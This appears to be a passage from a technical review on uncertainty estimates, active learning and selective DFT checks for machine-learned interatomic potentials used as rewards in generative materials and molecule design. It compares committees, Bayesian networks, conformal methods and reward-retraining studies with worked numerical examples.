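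### Committees against Bayesian networks

These rewards work only if the uncertainty tracks the error. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared a committee of five small networks with two kinds of Bayesian network: LRT, which treats the uncertainties of the parameters as independent, and radial, which links them. They tested them on 7,815 titanium dioxide structures and QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules.

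In the table, rank correlation measures how well the order of the uncertainties matches the order of the errors, with 1 for a perfect match. Overlap is the share of the most uncertain quarter of structures that were also in the least accurate quarter, which would be 25% by chance. Calibration error measures the difference between how often the true energies fell within the predicted ranges and how often they should have, so lower is better.

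| Test | Method | Average error (meV/atom) | Rank correlation | Overlap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiO₂, all data | Committee | 6 | 0.30 | 42% | 0.10 |
| | Bayesian, LRT | 21 | 0.34 | 42% | 0.13 |
| | Bayesian, radial | 21 | 0.13 | 35% | 0.06 |
| TiO₂, 20% of data | Committee | 35 | 0.45 | 55% | 0.20 |
| | Bayesian, LRT | 54 | 0.28 | 55% | 0.27 |
| | Bayesian, radial | 77 | 0.19 | 38% | 0.05 |
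| QM7 | Committee | 7.1 | 0.44 | 53% | 0.14 |
| | Bayesian, LRT | 7.7 | 0.15 | 35% | 0.15 |
| | Bayesian, radial | 7.5 | 0.11 | 33% | 0.25 |

The committee was the best choice overall, but even its uncertainties were only loosely related to its errors. At best, 55% of the structures it rated most uncertain were among those it predicted least accurately. The committee also predicted much faster, taking 0.03 seconds for the titanium dioxide test set, compared with 0.64 and 0.71 seconds for the Bayesian networks, which needed 20 draws for each prediction. Training took about an hour for each method. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the timings are a poor guide to the speed of universal potentials.

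The radial network shows that average calibration can be misleading. With 20% of the data, it had the lowest calibration error in the table, but its root-mean-square error was 466 meV/atom, six times its average error. A few of its errors must therefore have been very large, and Farris and colleagues report that its uncertainties for those structures were very low. So few structures hardly affect average calibration, but a search for low energies would favour any whose predicted energy was too low.

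### A trained error predictor

Mehdi and colleagues compared PROBE with a committee of four potentials on 3.76 million molecules that none of the models had seen. Each method had to predict whether the error of the potential AIMNet2 was below 1.64 kcal/mol, which was true for 60% of the molecules. PROBE was right for 71.6% of the molecules and the committee for 57.6%. The committee would have done better by calling every prediction reliable. The rank correlation between the spread of the committee's predictions and the actual error was only 0.229.

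The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because PROBE was trained on this exact task and nobody had adjusted the committee for it. The team also labelled the half of the molecules with the larger spread as unreliable, although only 40% were. Random labels in those proportions would be right 50% of the time, so the committee's spread does contain some information.

PROBE is most useful when its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It gave a probability of at least 90% to either "reliable" or "unreliable" for 23.9% of the molecules, and 93.2% of those classifications were correct. The average error was 0.71 kcal/mol for the molecules it classified as reliable and 10.22 kcal/mol for those it classified as unreliable. With a different potential, MACE-OFF23, and a limit of 0.36 kcal/mol, its overall accuracy was 80.5%.

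A reward could use PROBE's probability as a hard threshold or a penalty, but not directly as $u$, because the probability doesn't give the size of the error. An energy that is 2 kcal/mol too low and one that is 200 kcal/mol too low fall in the same class. Mehdi and colleagues tested PROBE only on molecular energies, and they expect it to do worse on chemical environments missing from the training data. PROBE is also a learned model, so a policy could find structures whose energies PROBE wrongly classifies as reliable.

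### Outside the training data

A search is most likely to need a warning when it leaves the training data. Beck and colleagues studied this case by training on structures of a drug-like molecule from simulations at 300 K and testing on structures from 1,200 K. Large force errors always came with large uncertainties. The relation was weaker for energies, and the structures with the largest energy errors had uncertainties that were too small. A committee of fully independent potentials had the same problem, so uncertainty is a less reliable check on a reward based on energy.

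In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested potentials much further from their training data. They built four kinds of committee for carbon, each with 100 members, using resampled training data, different random starting values, different stages of one training run, or one network with random parts switched off (dropout). The training data covered diamond, graphite and graphene. The team then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by 10% or 20% and compared the predicted energies with DFT.

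On structures like those in the training set, the average uncertainties and errors were of similar size. On structures unlike them, the uncertainty rose at first but more slowly than the error, then levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. For graphene, whose normal lattice spacing is about 2.46 Å, one committee's uncertainty was lower at 2.0 Å than at 2.3 Å. When the team stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising, and most of the DFT values lay outside the predicted range. Uncertainty estimates from SchNet, a graph neural network, were also overconfident and levelled off in some cases.

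If the estimated uncertainty falls with distance from the data, a cautious reward does harm, because the penalty shrinks as the structure becomes less realistic. Increasing $k$ strengthens the incentive to move further out. Raising the dropout rate in the committee increased the uncertainties, but at 80% the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. The team suspected that the network's internal signals had reached their maximum values and stopped responding, but found the same pattern near equilibrium, so the cause remains unclear.

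These committees were trained on fewer than 5,000 structures of a single element. Such extreme structures will come up less often with a universal potential, and simple checks on distances between atoms would reject the most compressed ones. But no similar check exists for an unfamiliar combination of elements.

### Errors that every member shares

A committee can also fail without extreme distortion. Suppose each member's energy error is $b+e_i$, with $b$ common to all members and $e_i$ different for each. The spread depends only on the $e_i$, so adding members gives a better estimate of their size but no information about $b$. Members trained on the same data will often share a large $b$ for chemistry that the data barely cover. This may have happened in the silver perchlorate searches, where eleven potentials favoured the structures containing O₂ by an average of 189 meV/atom, with a standard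 deviation of only 20. A penalty with $k=2$ would have removed about a fifth of that apparent gain.

Replacing one potential with another is an informal version of the same test. *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) trained a generator to lower the energy per atom according to UMA, then repeated the training with Orb, and the choice of potential made little difference. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one potential, but the two potentials could still share errors.

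Every member of a PBE-trained committee also shares PBE's own error, which is why Kellner and colleagues trained their ensemble on several functionals.

### A model too simple for its data

Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, point to misspecification as another cause of false confidence. A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters can match all the training data. Adding more data then lowers the model's estimated uncertainty without making its predictions correct.

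A committee of models can agree on a wrong prediction, as fitting a straight line to the curve $y=x^2$ between −1 and 1 shows. The best line is flat, at $y=1/3$, so at $x=0$ it is wrong by 0.33. If each committee member fit a different random sample of 10,000 points, they would all find nearly the same line, and their predictions at $x=0$ would differ by only about 0.003. This spread, which serves as the uncertainty estimate, is about a hundred times smaller than the error, and it keeps shrinking as the samples grow. Standard Bayesian methods have the same flaw because they concentrate on the parameters with the lowest average error, even when those parameters are clearly wrong for individual points.

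Perez and colleagues instead fit the model once for each training point, forcing it to match that point exactly and the rest as well as possible. In the example, the line forced through the point at $x=0$ gives the right value there, and each of the other lines is right at its own point, so together the lines cover the true curve. The researchers then draw new models from the range of parameters that these fits span.

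In a test of 500 such models on tungsten structures outside the training set, the true value fell outside the range of predictions for 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of force components. The method was also applied to the universal potential MACE-MPA-0 by adding a simple correction to its energies. On structures covering 89 elements, the DFT energy fell outside the predicted range in 1% of cases.

A cautious reward could use the highest energy in the ensemble instead of $E+ku$. That would protect against much of the error caused by an oversimplified model, but the ranges can be wide. For tungsten surfaces, the spread was about four times the actual error, and a penalty that large could reject many good structures. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about 480 failures in a run that evaluates 48,000 crystals, and training would favour those with falsely low energies.

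### Calibration under optimization

Researchers often correct an overconfident uncertainty estimate by comparing it with known errors. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) describe a standard method for this, called conformal prediction, in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*. The method takes a set of structures with known DFT results, divides the error for each structure by its estimated uncertainty $u$, and sorts the ratios. With 999 structures and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 900th smallest ratio. The error for a new structure will then be at most $q\,u$ with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the distribution of the errors.

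This guarantee requires the new structure to be exchangeable with the calibration set, as if someone had drawn them all from the same pool in random order. A policy trained on the resulting reward breaks that condition because it favors structures with high scores. Suppose the bound fails for 10% of the original generator's crystals, making their cautious reward 200 meV/atom too high. Training can raise their share to 45%, as with the family of underestimated crystals in the earlier example. The bound then holds for only 55% of crystals instead of 90%, although neither the potential nor its calibration has changed.

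Standard conformal prediction also multiplies every uncertainty by the same $q$, so in a reward it only changes $k$. Ho and colleagues let the factor depend on each atom's surroundings, which can change the ranking of structures. In their tests, the resulting uncertainties followed the actual errors much more closely. But they calibrated forces and expect total energies to be harder, partly because each structure provides a force for every atom but only one energy. Letting the factor vary also gives up the exact guarantee.

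### Rewards for looking certain

Once the reward contains $u$, a policy can raise its reward by lowering the uncertainty instead of the energy. With $k=2$, reducing $u$ from 0.10 to 0.02 eV/atom raises the reward as much as lowering a crystal's energy from 0.16 eV/atom above the hull to the hull. The easiest way to reduce $u$ is often to produce structures that resemble the training data, which is safe but hinders the search for new materials much as a strong KL penalty does.

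In the study of chemical language models, the researchers observed such a shift towards molecules with low uncertainty. It occurred even in a test system with perfectly calibrated uncertainty, so good calibration doesn't prevent a loss of variety. In that system, the shift came earliest when the researchers combined two uncertainty-based strategies. They suggest that the two put redundant pressure on the policy.

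A policy can also find structures whose estimated uncertainty is low by chance. In a committee of four with independent, normally distributed errors, the measured spread is less than a quarter of the true spread for about 2% of structures. In a run of 48,000 crystals, that would be nearly 1,000, and a reward that penalizes uncertainty would favor them. With ten members, it happens for about 1 structure in 20,000. Larger committees therefore protect against chance agreement, but not against errors the members share.

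Nobody seems to have measured the net result of these effects for energy rewards. Three searches of arXiv found no study that trained a policy on an uncertainty-penalized energy and checked its output with DFT, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest examples reward other properties. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025), the reward came from predictors of drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and binding strength. The predictors' uncertainties were well calibrated on the test datasets, but may not have been for the molecules the trained generator produced.

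A direct test would be to train the same generator with the same potential at $k=0$ and $k=2$, then run DFT on a random sample of crystals from each version. The results would need to include the number of new stable crystals each version found as well as its error rate, because a policy that produced only familiar crystals could have a very low error rate without finding any new ones.

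## Active learning and selective DFT checks

An uncertainty penalty can steer a policy away from a false minimum, but it leaves the minimum in the potential. Active learning removes the minimum by computing the structure with DFT and retraining the potential on the result. GOFEE does this when it searches for structures of a single compound. Running the same loop alongside a generator is harder because every retraining changes the reward. DFT can also filter finished candidates, and two studies from October 2026 give rules for deciding which ones need a DFT check.

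### Optimize, compute, retrain

The loop has four steps:

1. Optimize on the current potential, by relaxing random structures, running a simulation or training a policy.
2. Select some of the structures this produces.
3. Compute their energies and forces with DFT.
4. Retrain the potential on the old and new results, then return to step 1.

The third step usually needs only a single-point calculation, which gives the energy and forces of a structure without relaxing it. At a false minimum, the potential's forces are zero but the DFT forces generally aren't, so one calculation gives both the DFT energy and the direction the atoms should move. A DFT relaxation of 100 steps would take about 100 times as long.

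False minima are especially useful training data because the potential is badly wrong there. The cubic fit to a Morse curve in an earlier section gave −4.50 eV for a bond stretched by 0.75 Å, where the true energy is 2.41 eV. Suppose someone computes that one structure and adds a fourth-power term to match it:

$$E_\text{fit}(x) = D\left(a^2x^2 - a^3x^3 + 0.341\,a^4x^4\right).$$

The energy no longer falls without limit, and the only minimum left is the real one. A calculation at a stretch of 0.05 Å would have differed from the cubic by just 0.2 meV, so adding it would have left the fit almost unchanged. The new curve is still wrong at larger stretches, giving 39 eV instead of 3.6 eV at 1.5 Å. Because the predicted energy there is too high, a search for low energies won't sample that region, and the loop won't correct the error.

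*Global structure searches under varying temperatures and pressures* (2025) reports the same benefit for silicon. Adding each search's minima and their DFT results to the training data made the potential much more accurate for such minima after three rounds.

The structures should come from the potential currently in use. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the universal potential MACE-MP-0b to simulate a liquid containing lithium and cobalt ions, then fine-tuned the potential on structures from that simulation alone. The fine-tuned version produced fictitious reactions because its own simulations reached structures that were absent from the original simulation. Only repeated rounds of simulation and fine-tuning covered those structures. Retraining can also create new false minima, as it did in the Landscape17 tests, so each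 round has to include a new search.

### When to stop

Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies and describe a typical rule that stops the loop when uncertainty along the simulations of interest falls below a threshold. They also warn that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most, so this rule can stop the loop too early. Stopping when new structures no longer change the potential much is safer, but it still depends on the search having found the bad structures.

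A more direct test of a reward is to run DFT on a random sample of the policy's latest output. If none of 100 sampled structures is a false minimum, then false minima make up less than 3% of the output, with 95% confidence. This result applies only to that version of the policy, because further training can still lead it to errors in the reward that the sample missed.

### Random searches that train their own potential

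Boron was an early test of the loop. Most of its crystals consist of linked 12-atom icosahedra, and no existing potential described several of them reliably. Deringer, Pickard and Csányi (2017), in *Data-driven learning of total and local energies in elemental boron*, used PBE to compute 1,500 random structures and fitted a Gaussian-process potential to the results. They relaxed new random structures with this potential, used PBE to compute snapshots from early and late in each relaxation, and refitted. After four rounds and some additions by hand, the data contained 8,388 single-point calculations, and the potential closely reproduced the energies of the main boron crystals.

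The loop wasn't fully automatic. Deringer and colleagues had to include distorted copies of known crystals from the start, because without them early versions of the potential failed to find the most stable structure. They also needed a smoother potential for searching than for the final fit, because the more detailed setting made early relaxations unstable.

The procedure in *De novo exploration and self-guided learning of potential-energy surfaces* (Bernstein, Csányi and Deringer, 2019) did not need known crystals. In each round, the program relaxed 10,000 random structures and chose 100 structures from all the steps of those relaxations for DFT, favouring low energy and then variety. The error for one form of boron fell from 175 to 51 meV/atom between 400 and 500 DFT calculations, when the first distorted icosahedra entered the data. It dropped below 10 meV/atom before 2,000 calculations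 and was below 4 at the end, after 2,500. The same procedure worked for carbon, silicon and titanium. The final error was well below 1 meV/atom for diamond and about 4 for graphite.

Later work made such potentials faster to produce. *Beyond theory driven discovery* (2024) describes disposable potentials, which researchers train quickly on many small, varied structures for use in a single search. Liu, Morrow and colleagues automated the whole loop in a program called autoplex, described in *An automated framework for exploring and learning potential-energy surfaces* (2024). About 500 calculations brought the error for silicon's diamond form to around 10 meV/atom, but an unusual open framework of silicon took a few thousand.

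The autoplex tests on titanium oxides also show that a loop can produce a potential that works only for a narrow range of compositions. The table compares a potential trained only on TiO₂ with one trained on titanium–oxygen structures of any composition.

| Structure | Error, trained on TiO₂ only (meV/atom) | Error, trained on all compositions (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| TiO₂, rutile | 0.2 | 1.8 |
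| TiO₂, baddeleyite type | 1.1 | 28 |
| Ti₂O₃ | 144 | 9.1 |
| TiO | more than 1,000 | 0.6 |

The first potential was accurate for TiO₂ but useless for TiO, even though both contain the same two elements. Broader training corrected this, but the resulting potential was much less accurate for one form of TiO₂.

This problem is far larger for a generator that chooses its own elements. The 89 elements covered by a typical universal potential form 3,916 pairs. At 2,500 calculations per pair, a loop would need almost 10 million calculations, without covering any compound of three elements. What a potential learns from one chemistry can carry over to related ones, so the real number should be lower. *Learning Between the Lines* (2026) covered 12 metals with 10,131 structures by running its loop first on single metals, then on pairs, and then on combinations of three.

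### Starting from a universal potential

Universal potentials have removed much of the early work. *Iterative learning scheme for crystal structure prediction with anharmonic lattice dynamics* (2025) began its search with MatterSim, which could already relax random crystals at high pressure, so the loop could skip the high-energy random structures that Deringer and colleagues had needed at the start. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) also starts from a universal potential in one of its versions. In each round, it recomputes 200 structures with DFT and retrains on them.

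Fine-tuning can make a potential less accurate on chemistry it handled well before, which Chepkasov and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting. If the potential supplies a generator's reward, correcting errors in one family of compounds could introduce new ones in another. Mixing older data into each round of fine-tuning, as the study with MatterSim did, should reduce the risk.

The importance of the selection rule is less clear. Chepkasov and colleagues find that active learning often cuts the number of DFT calculations for a specific material by a factor of ten, but that the field has no standard way to show that it beats a well-chosen random sample. The MatterSim study picked structures at random from those its search had found. For reward exploitation, drawing structures from the current optimizer may matter more than how they are selected.

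### Looking for uncertain structures

Searches that aim for uncertainty instead of low energy can find errors in both directions, including the false barriers that hide good structures.

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, look for structures that are both uncertain and likely to occur. The program starts from a known geometry $X$, moves the atoms by a small displacement $\delta$, and adjusts $\delta$ step by step to maximize

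$$e^{-\bar{E}(X_\delta)/kT}\;\sigma_F^2(X_\delta).$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the average energy predicted by a committee, $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the committee's forces, and $kT$ controls how high in energy the search can go. The full formula also divides by a constant, which doesn't affect the best $\delta$. With $kT$ at 20 kcal/mol, a structure at 10 kcal/mol with a variance of 1 scores 0.61, while one at 60 kcal/mol with a variance of 5 scores 0.25. Without the first factor, the search could use its DFT calculations on molecules too distorted to appear in real simulations.

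Because the first factor uses the *predicted* energy, it treats a false minimum as likely. The search therefore favors the same structures that a policy would exploit, provided the committee disagrees about them, but it misses errors that every member shares.

The team tested this on ammonia, a four-atom molecule, starting with 78 geometries and adding 30 per round. The first committee underestimated the barrier for turning the molecule inside out by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round, the error was less than 0.25 kcal/mol. None of the first committee's simulations stayed physically reasonable, but 83% did after two rounds, compared with 63% for a committee trained on randomly distorted geometries. A simulation failed if two hydrogens came too close together or too far apart, or if the predicted energy fell below that of the real minimum.

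Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, drive a simulation by subtracting the potential's uncertainty from its predicted energy, much as GOFEE does. The atoms then tend to move into regions where the potential's predictions are uncertain. The simulation stops when the uncertainty passes a limit, and the program selects structures from the run for reference calculations. If the uncertainties are underestimated, the simulation stops too late and the atoms can reach unphysical positions, where DFT often fails to converge. The team therefore calibrates the uncertainties with conformal prediction at a high confidence level.

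For alanine dipeptide, this loop reached an energy error of 1.97 meV/atom at 300 K, less than one-thirteenth of the error from unbiased simulations at 300 or 600 K. An unbiased simulation at 1,200 K did about as well, but a researcher would have to know in advance that 1,200 K is hot enough to explore the molecule without breaking it. The reference energies came from a force field, which can't break bonds, rather than from DFT, so this test was easier than most real cases.

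In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno and colleagues use an AI agent that proposes physical reasons why a potential might fail and tests them with simulations that need little compute. The agent passes only the most suspicious cases to human experts, along with a suggested way to verify them.

### Retraining the reward

Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022), in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, ran the active learning loop during reinforcement learning. In their method, ACRL, the policy trains on rewards predicted by neural networks. The molecular tasks used three such networks. Every 500 episodes, the program retrained them on 400 more molecules that the policy had visited, along with the molecules' true values. It chose these molecules because the networks' predictions for them differed. The table compares the resulting policy with one whose reward model never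 changed.

| Task | Source of the true reward | True evaluations | Predictions | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a drug-like or fat-soluble molecule in 40 changes | simple formulas | about 4,000 | about 200,000 | higher true scores |
| Adjust a molecule's orbital energies in 5 changes | xTB | about 4,000 | about 25,000 | no clear difference |
| Reduce drag on a wing | fluid simulation | about 3,000 | about 9,000,000 | much lower drag |

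In the drug-likeness task, the policy with a fixed reward model learned to exploit the model's errors. The training data contained only molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms, and the policy could build much larger ones with 40 changes. In the xTB task, the policy could make only five changes, so it stayed close to the training data and had few errors to exploit. Both the fixed and the retrained models agreed well with xTB when the team recomputed random molecules from that task. Retraining therefore seems worth the computing time mainly when the policy can move far from the original data. The xTB reward depended on the energies of two orbitals, not on the total energy, so the result doesn't show how often a policy would find false minima.

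Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal Design Amidst Noisy DFT Signals*, fine-tuned a reward model during training to design crystals with a chosen band gap. Policies learned well when machine-learned models supplied the reward, but failed to converge when the true reward came from DFT. The team suspects that noise in the DFT band gaps was the cause. Failed calculations may also have contributed, since they were common in the group's later experiments with CrystalGym. Total energies are usually easier to compute reliably than band gaps, so an energy reward might do better, but neither this study nor ACRL tested one.

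### A reward that moves

Retraining the reward model can disrupt learning even when it makes the rewards more accurate, because many algorithms reuse stored experience. ACRL saves each predicted reward with its step, so after retraining, the policy still learns partly from outdated rewards. Recomputing the stored rewards with the new model would fix this and would take little computation when the model is a fast potential.

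Retraining a potential also changes the energies it predicts for the reference phases. If the hull still comes from the old version, every candidate's energy above hull includes the mismatch between the two versions, as happened with vanadium pentachloride. The energies of reference phases near the hull therefore need recomputing after each round.

If retraining raises all the energies by 50 meV/atom, methods that compare each reward with a running average will score every new crystal as worse than average until the average catches up. GRPO avoids this because a shift shared by the whole group cancels.

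Correcting one error can also push the policy towards another. Suppose two families of crystals each make up 10% of the original generator's output, and the potential underestimates their energies by 200 and 150 meV/atom. If all the crystals are otherwise equally stable, the optimal policy at $\tau=0.1$ eV/atom gives the families 37% and 23% of its output. Once the loop finds and corrects the first error, the first family's optimal share drops to 7%, but the second's grows to 33%. The round was useful because the total share of falsely rewarded crystals nearly halved, but anyone monitoring only the second family would see exploitation get worse until another round corrects the second error.

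The reward curve is a poor guide to progress because the average reward often falls after retraining, when false rewards disappear. A fixed set of DFT checks on randomly chosen output from each round gives a better comparison.

### Setting a threshold for DFT

When the potential and the policy are final, DFT can still check the output, but usually not all of it. Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, decide which molecular geometries to check using a method called conformal risk control. A small model first predicts the potential's error for each geometry, and every geometry with a score above a threshold $\lambda$ goes to DFT. To choose $\lambda$, the method uses $n$ molecules with known DFT results and takes the largest value that satisfies

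$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha\,\bar{L}.$$

$L_i(\lambda)$ is the total error left in molecule $i$ after running DFT on the selected geometries, capped at $B$ so that no single molecule can dominate. $\bar{L}$ is the average error per molecule without any DFT, measured on a separate set, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $\bar{L}$ that the user will tolerate. The method guarantees that the expected error left in a new molecule is at most $\alpha\bar{L}$.

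With 99 molecules, $\bar{L}=2$, $B=10$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the remaining errors can total at most 50, or 0.51 per molecule. This limit is below the target of 0.6 to leave a safety margin for the next, unseen molecule.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the error predictions are, but with poor predictions more geometries go to DFT. Ryu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting errors on eight combinations of dataset and potential, with $\alpha=0.3$.

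| Score used to choose geometries | Share sent to DFT |
|---|---|
| True errors (a perfect score) | 54.4% |
| Model based on the geometry | 57.8% |
| Disagreement among three potentials | 61.9% |
| Trained combination of the same disagreements | 67.5% |
| Random | 71.6% |

The geometry model needed 7% fewer DFT calculations than plain disagreement and 14% fewer than the trained combination. Its advantage was largest when the user's DFT method differed from the one used to generate the potentials' training data. In that situation the three potentials tend to make the same errors, which disagreement can't reveal but a model trained on known errors can learn. Plain disagreement did best in a case where a few catastrophic failures of one potential caused nearly all the error. A policy is also most likely to exploit this kind of error.

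The savings are modest in absolute terms because even a perfect score would send more than half the geometries to DFT at this tolerance.

Checking only some shapes with DFT can also make a ranking worse. Suppose two shapes of a molecule have true energies of 0 and 1 kcal/mol, and the potential puts both 5 kcal/mol too low, at −5 and −4, so their ranking is still right. If only the first shape is recalculated with DFT, its energy becomes 0, and the second now looks more stable by 4 kcal/mol. This is the same mistake as comparing a candidate and a hull computed with different methods. In three of the eight combinations, selective DFT made it harder to identify the most stable shape than using no DFT at all. Ryu and colleagues note that the method can instead control the chance of picking the wrong shape, which required DFT calculations for 8–61% of the geometries.

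Like the conformal guarantee in the previous section, this one requires the new molecules to be exchangeable with the calibration molecules, and an optimizer breaks that condition. The method can still filter the output of a finished policy if the calibration molecules are a random sample of that output. If training then continues on the filtered results, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Discard, compute or attempt

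*CrystalJev* deals with a decision about each candidate crystal: give up on it, check it with DFT, or go straight to an attempt to make it. Let $p$ be the probability that the crystal is stable, $c$ the cost of an attempt and $k$ the cost of a DFT calculation, both as fractions of the value of a success. If DFT always gives the right answer about stability, the three choices are worth

$$\text{discard: } 0,\qquad \text{attempt: } p-c,\qquad \text{compute: } p(1-c)-k.$$

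The third value follows because the chemist spends $k$ on DFT in every case but makes the attempt only if DFT finds the crystal stable. Running DFT is better than discarding the crystal when $p>k/(1-c)$, and better than attempting it immediately when $p<1-k/c$.

If an attempt costs half the value of a success ($c=0.5$) and a DFT calculation costs a twentieth of that value ($k=0.05$), the limits are 0.10 and 0.90.

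| Probability of stability | Discard | Attempt | Compute first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.025 | discard |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.10 | compute |
| 0.95 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.425 | attempt |

If the penalty for a DFT calculation is only a thousandth of the value of a success, the limits move to 0.002 and 0.998, and almost every candidate is worth computing. This may be the more realistic case for a short list, because laboratory synthesis typically takes far more effort than one DFT relaxation. The rule saves more when there are hundreds of thousands of crystals to choose from.

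*CrystalJev* also applies this reasoning to relaxation with a learned potential. With enough computing time to relax only 10% of the candidates, relaxing the most promising ones first captured at most 4% of the benefit of relaxing all of them, because the program would have attempted those anyway. Relaxing the candidates closest to the decision boundary instead captured 76–78%.

That result depends on the probabilities being right. If a policy has been trained to exploit the potential, false minima concentrate among the candidates rated almost certain to be stable, so a sample of those candidates needs DFT checks too.

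The study tested its stability probabilities on 8,000 new crystals made by swapping elements in known ones. In a random sample of these, 5.7% were stable according to DFT. Forecasts calibrated on an older set of candidates were 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points too high, but a few hundred DFT results from the new crystals largely removed the bias. These crystals came from a fixed procedure rather than an optimizer, so the errors for a trained policy could well be larger.

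Active learning can bias the probabilities the other way. In simulated loops that recalibrated on the structures selected for computation, the forecasts underestimated the number of remaining stable crystals by 76–80%, because the selected structures were not representative of the rest. Reserving part of each DFT batch for random candidates would provide an unbiased sample for calibration.

The result of a DFT stability check also depends on which reference phases the hull includes. Of the 100 crystals that the potential ORB-v3 ranked highest, 98 were stable in DFT calculations relative to the Materials Project hull, but only 52 were stable relative to a hull that included phases from a larger database. Retraining the potential can't correct this, because the discrepancy came from missing reference phases, not from the candidates' energies.

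### Errors in the DFT labels

Active learning can't correct the errors of its reference method. For example, quartz is the most stable form of silicon dioxide under ordinary conditions, but PBE predicts that α-cristobalite is more stable by 7.9 meV/atom. When Liu, Morrow and colleagues ran autoplex with PBE, the loop worked as intended, so the finished potential reproduced this error, predicting that α-cristobalite is more stable by 7.5 meV/atom.

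One response is to check the surviving candidates with progressively better methods. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (Basu, 2026) replaces 81% of the DFT calculations with a simple model in a search for impurities that change an oxide's band gap. It runs PBE for the rest, then uses PBE+U to recheck candidates with d electrons and relaxation to recheck those whose impurity atom fits badly. Four of the ten systems that went through more than one stage changed category. PBE+U raised the calculated band gap of zinc oxide containing vanadium by 3.69 eV, a correction that relaxation could not provide. Relaxation raised the gap of strontium titanate containing indium from 0.81 to 3.48 eV, and PBE+U could not have helped there because indium has no partly filled d shell.

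These are band gaps, which depend more strongly on the electronic structure than total energies do, but the same approach could work for stability. If PBE made a good crystal look unstable and the policy therefore never generated it, however, this approach can't recover it.

Changing the reference method before the loop starts avoids that problem. When Liu, Morrow and colleagues repeated the silicon dioxide search with SCAN, the potential correctly placed α-cristobalite 7.5 meV/atom above quartz. For quartz, reducing the potential's error to 1 meV/atom took less than 10,000 processor core-hours with either functional, nominally about $100. Cristobalite took more computation with SCAN than with PBE, but only tens of thousands of core-hours.
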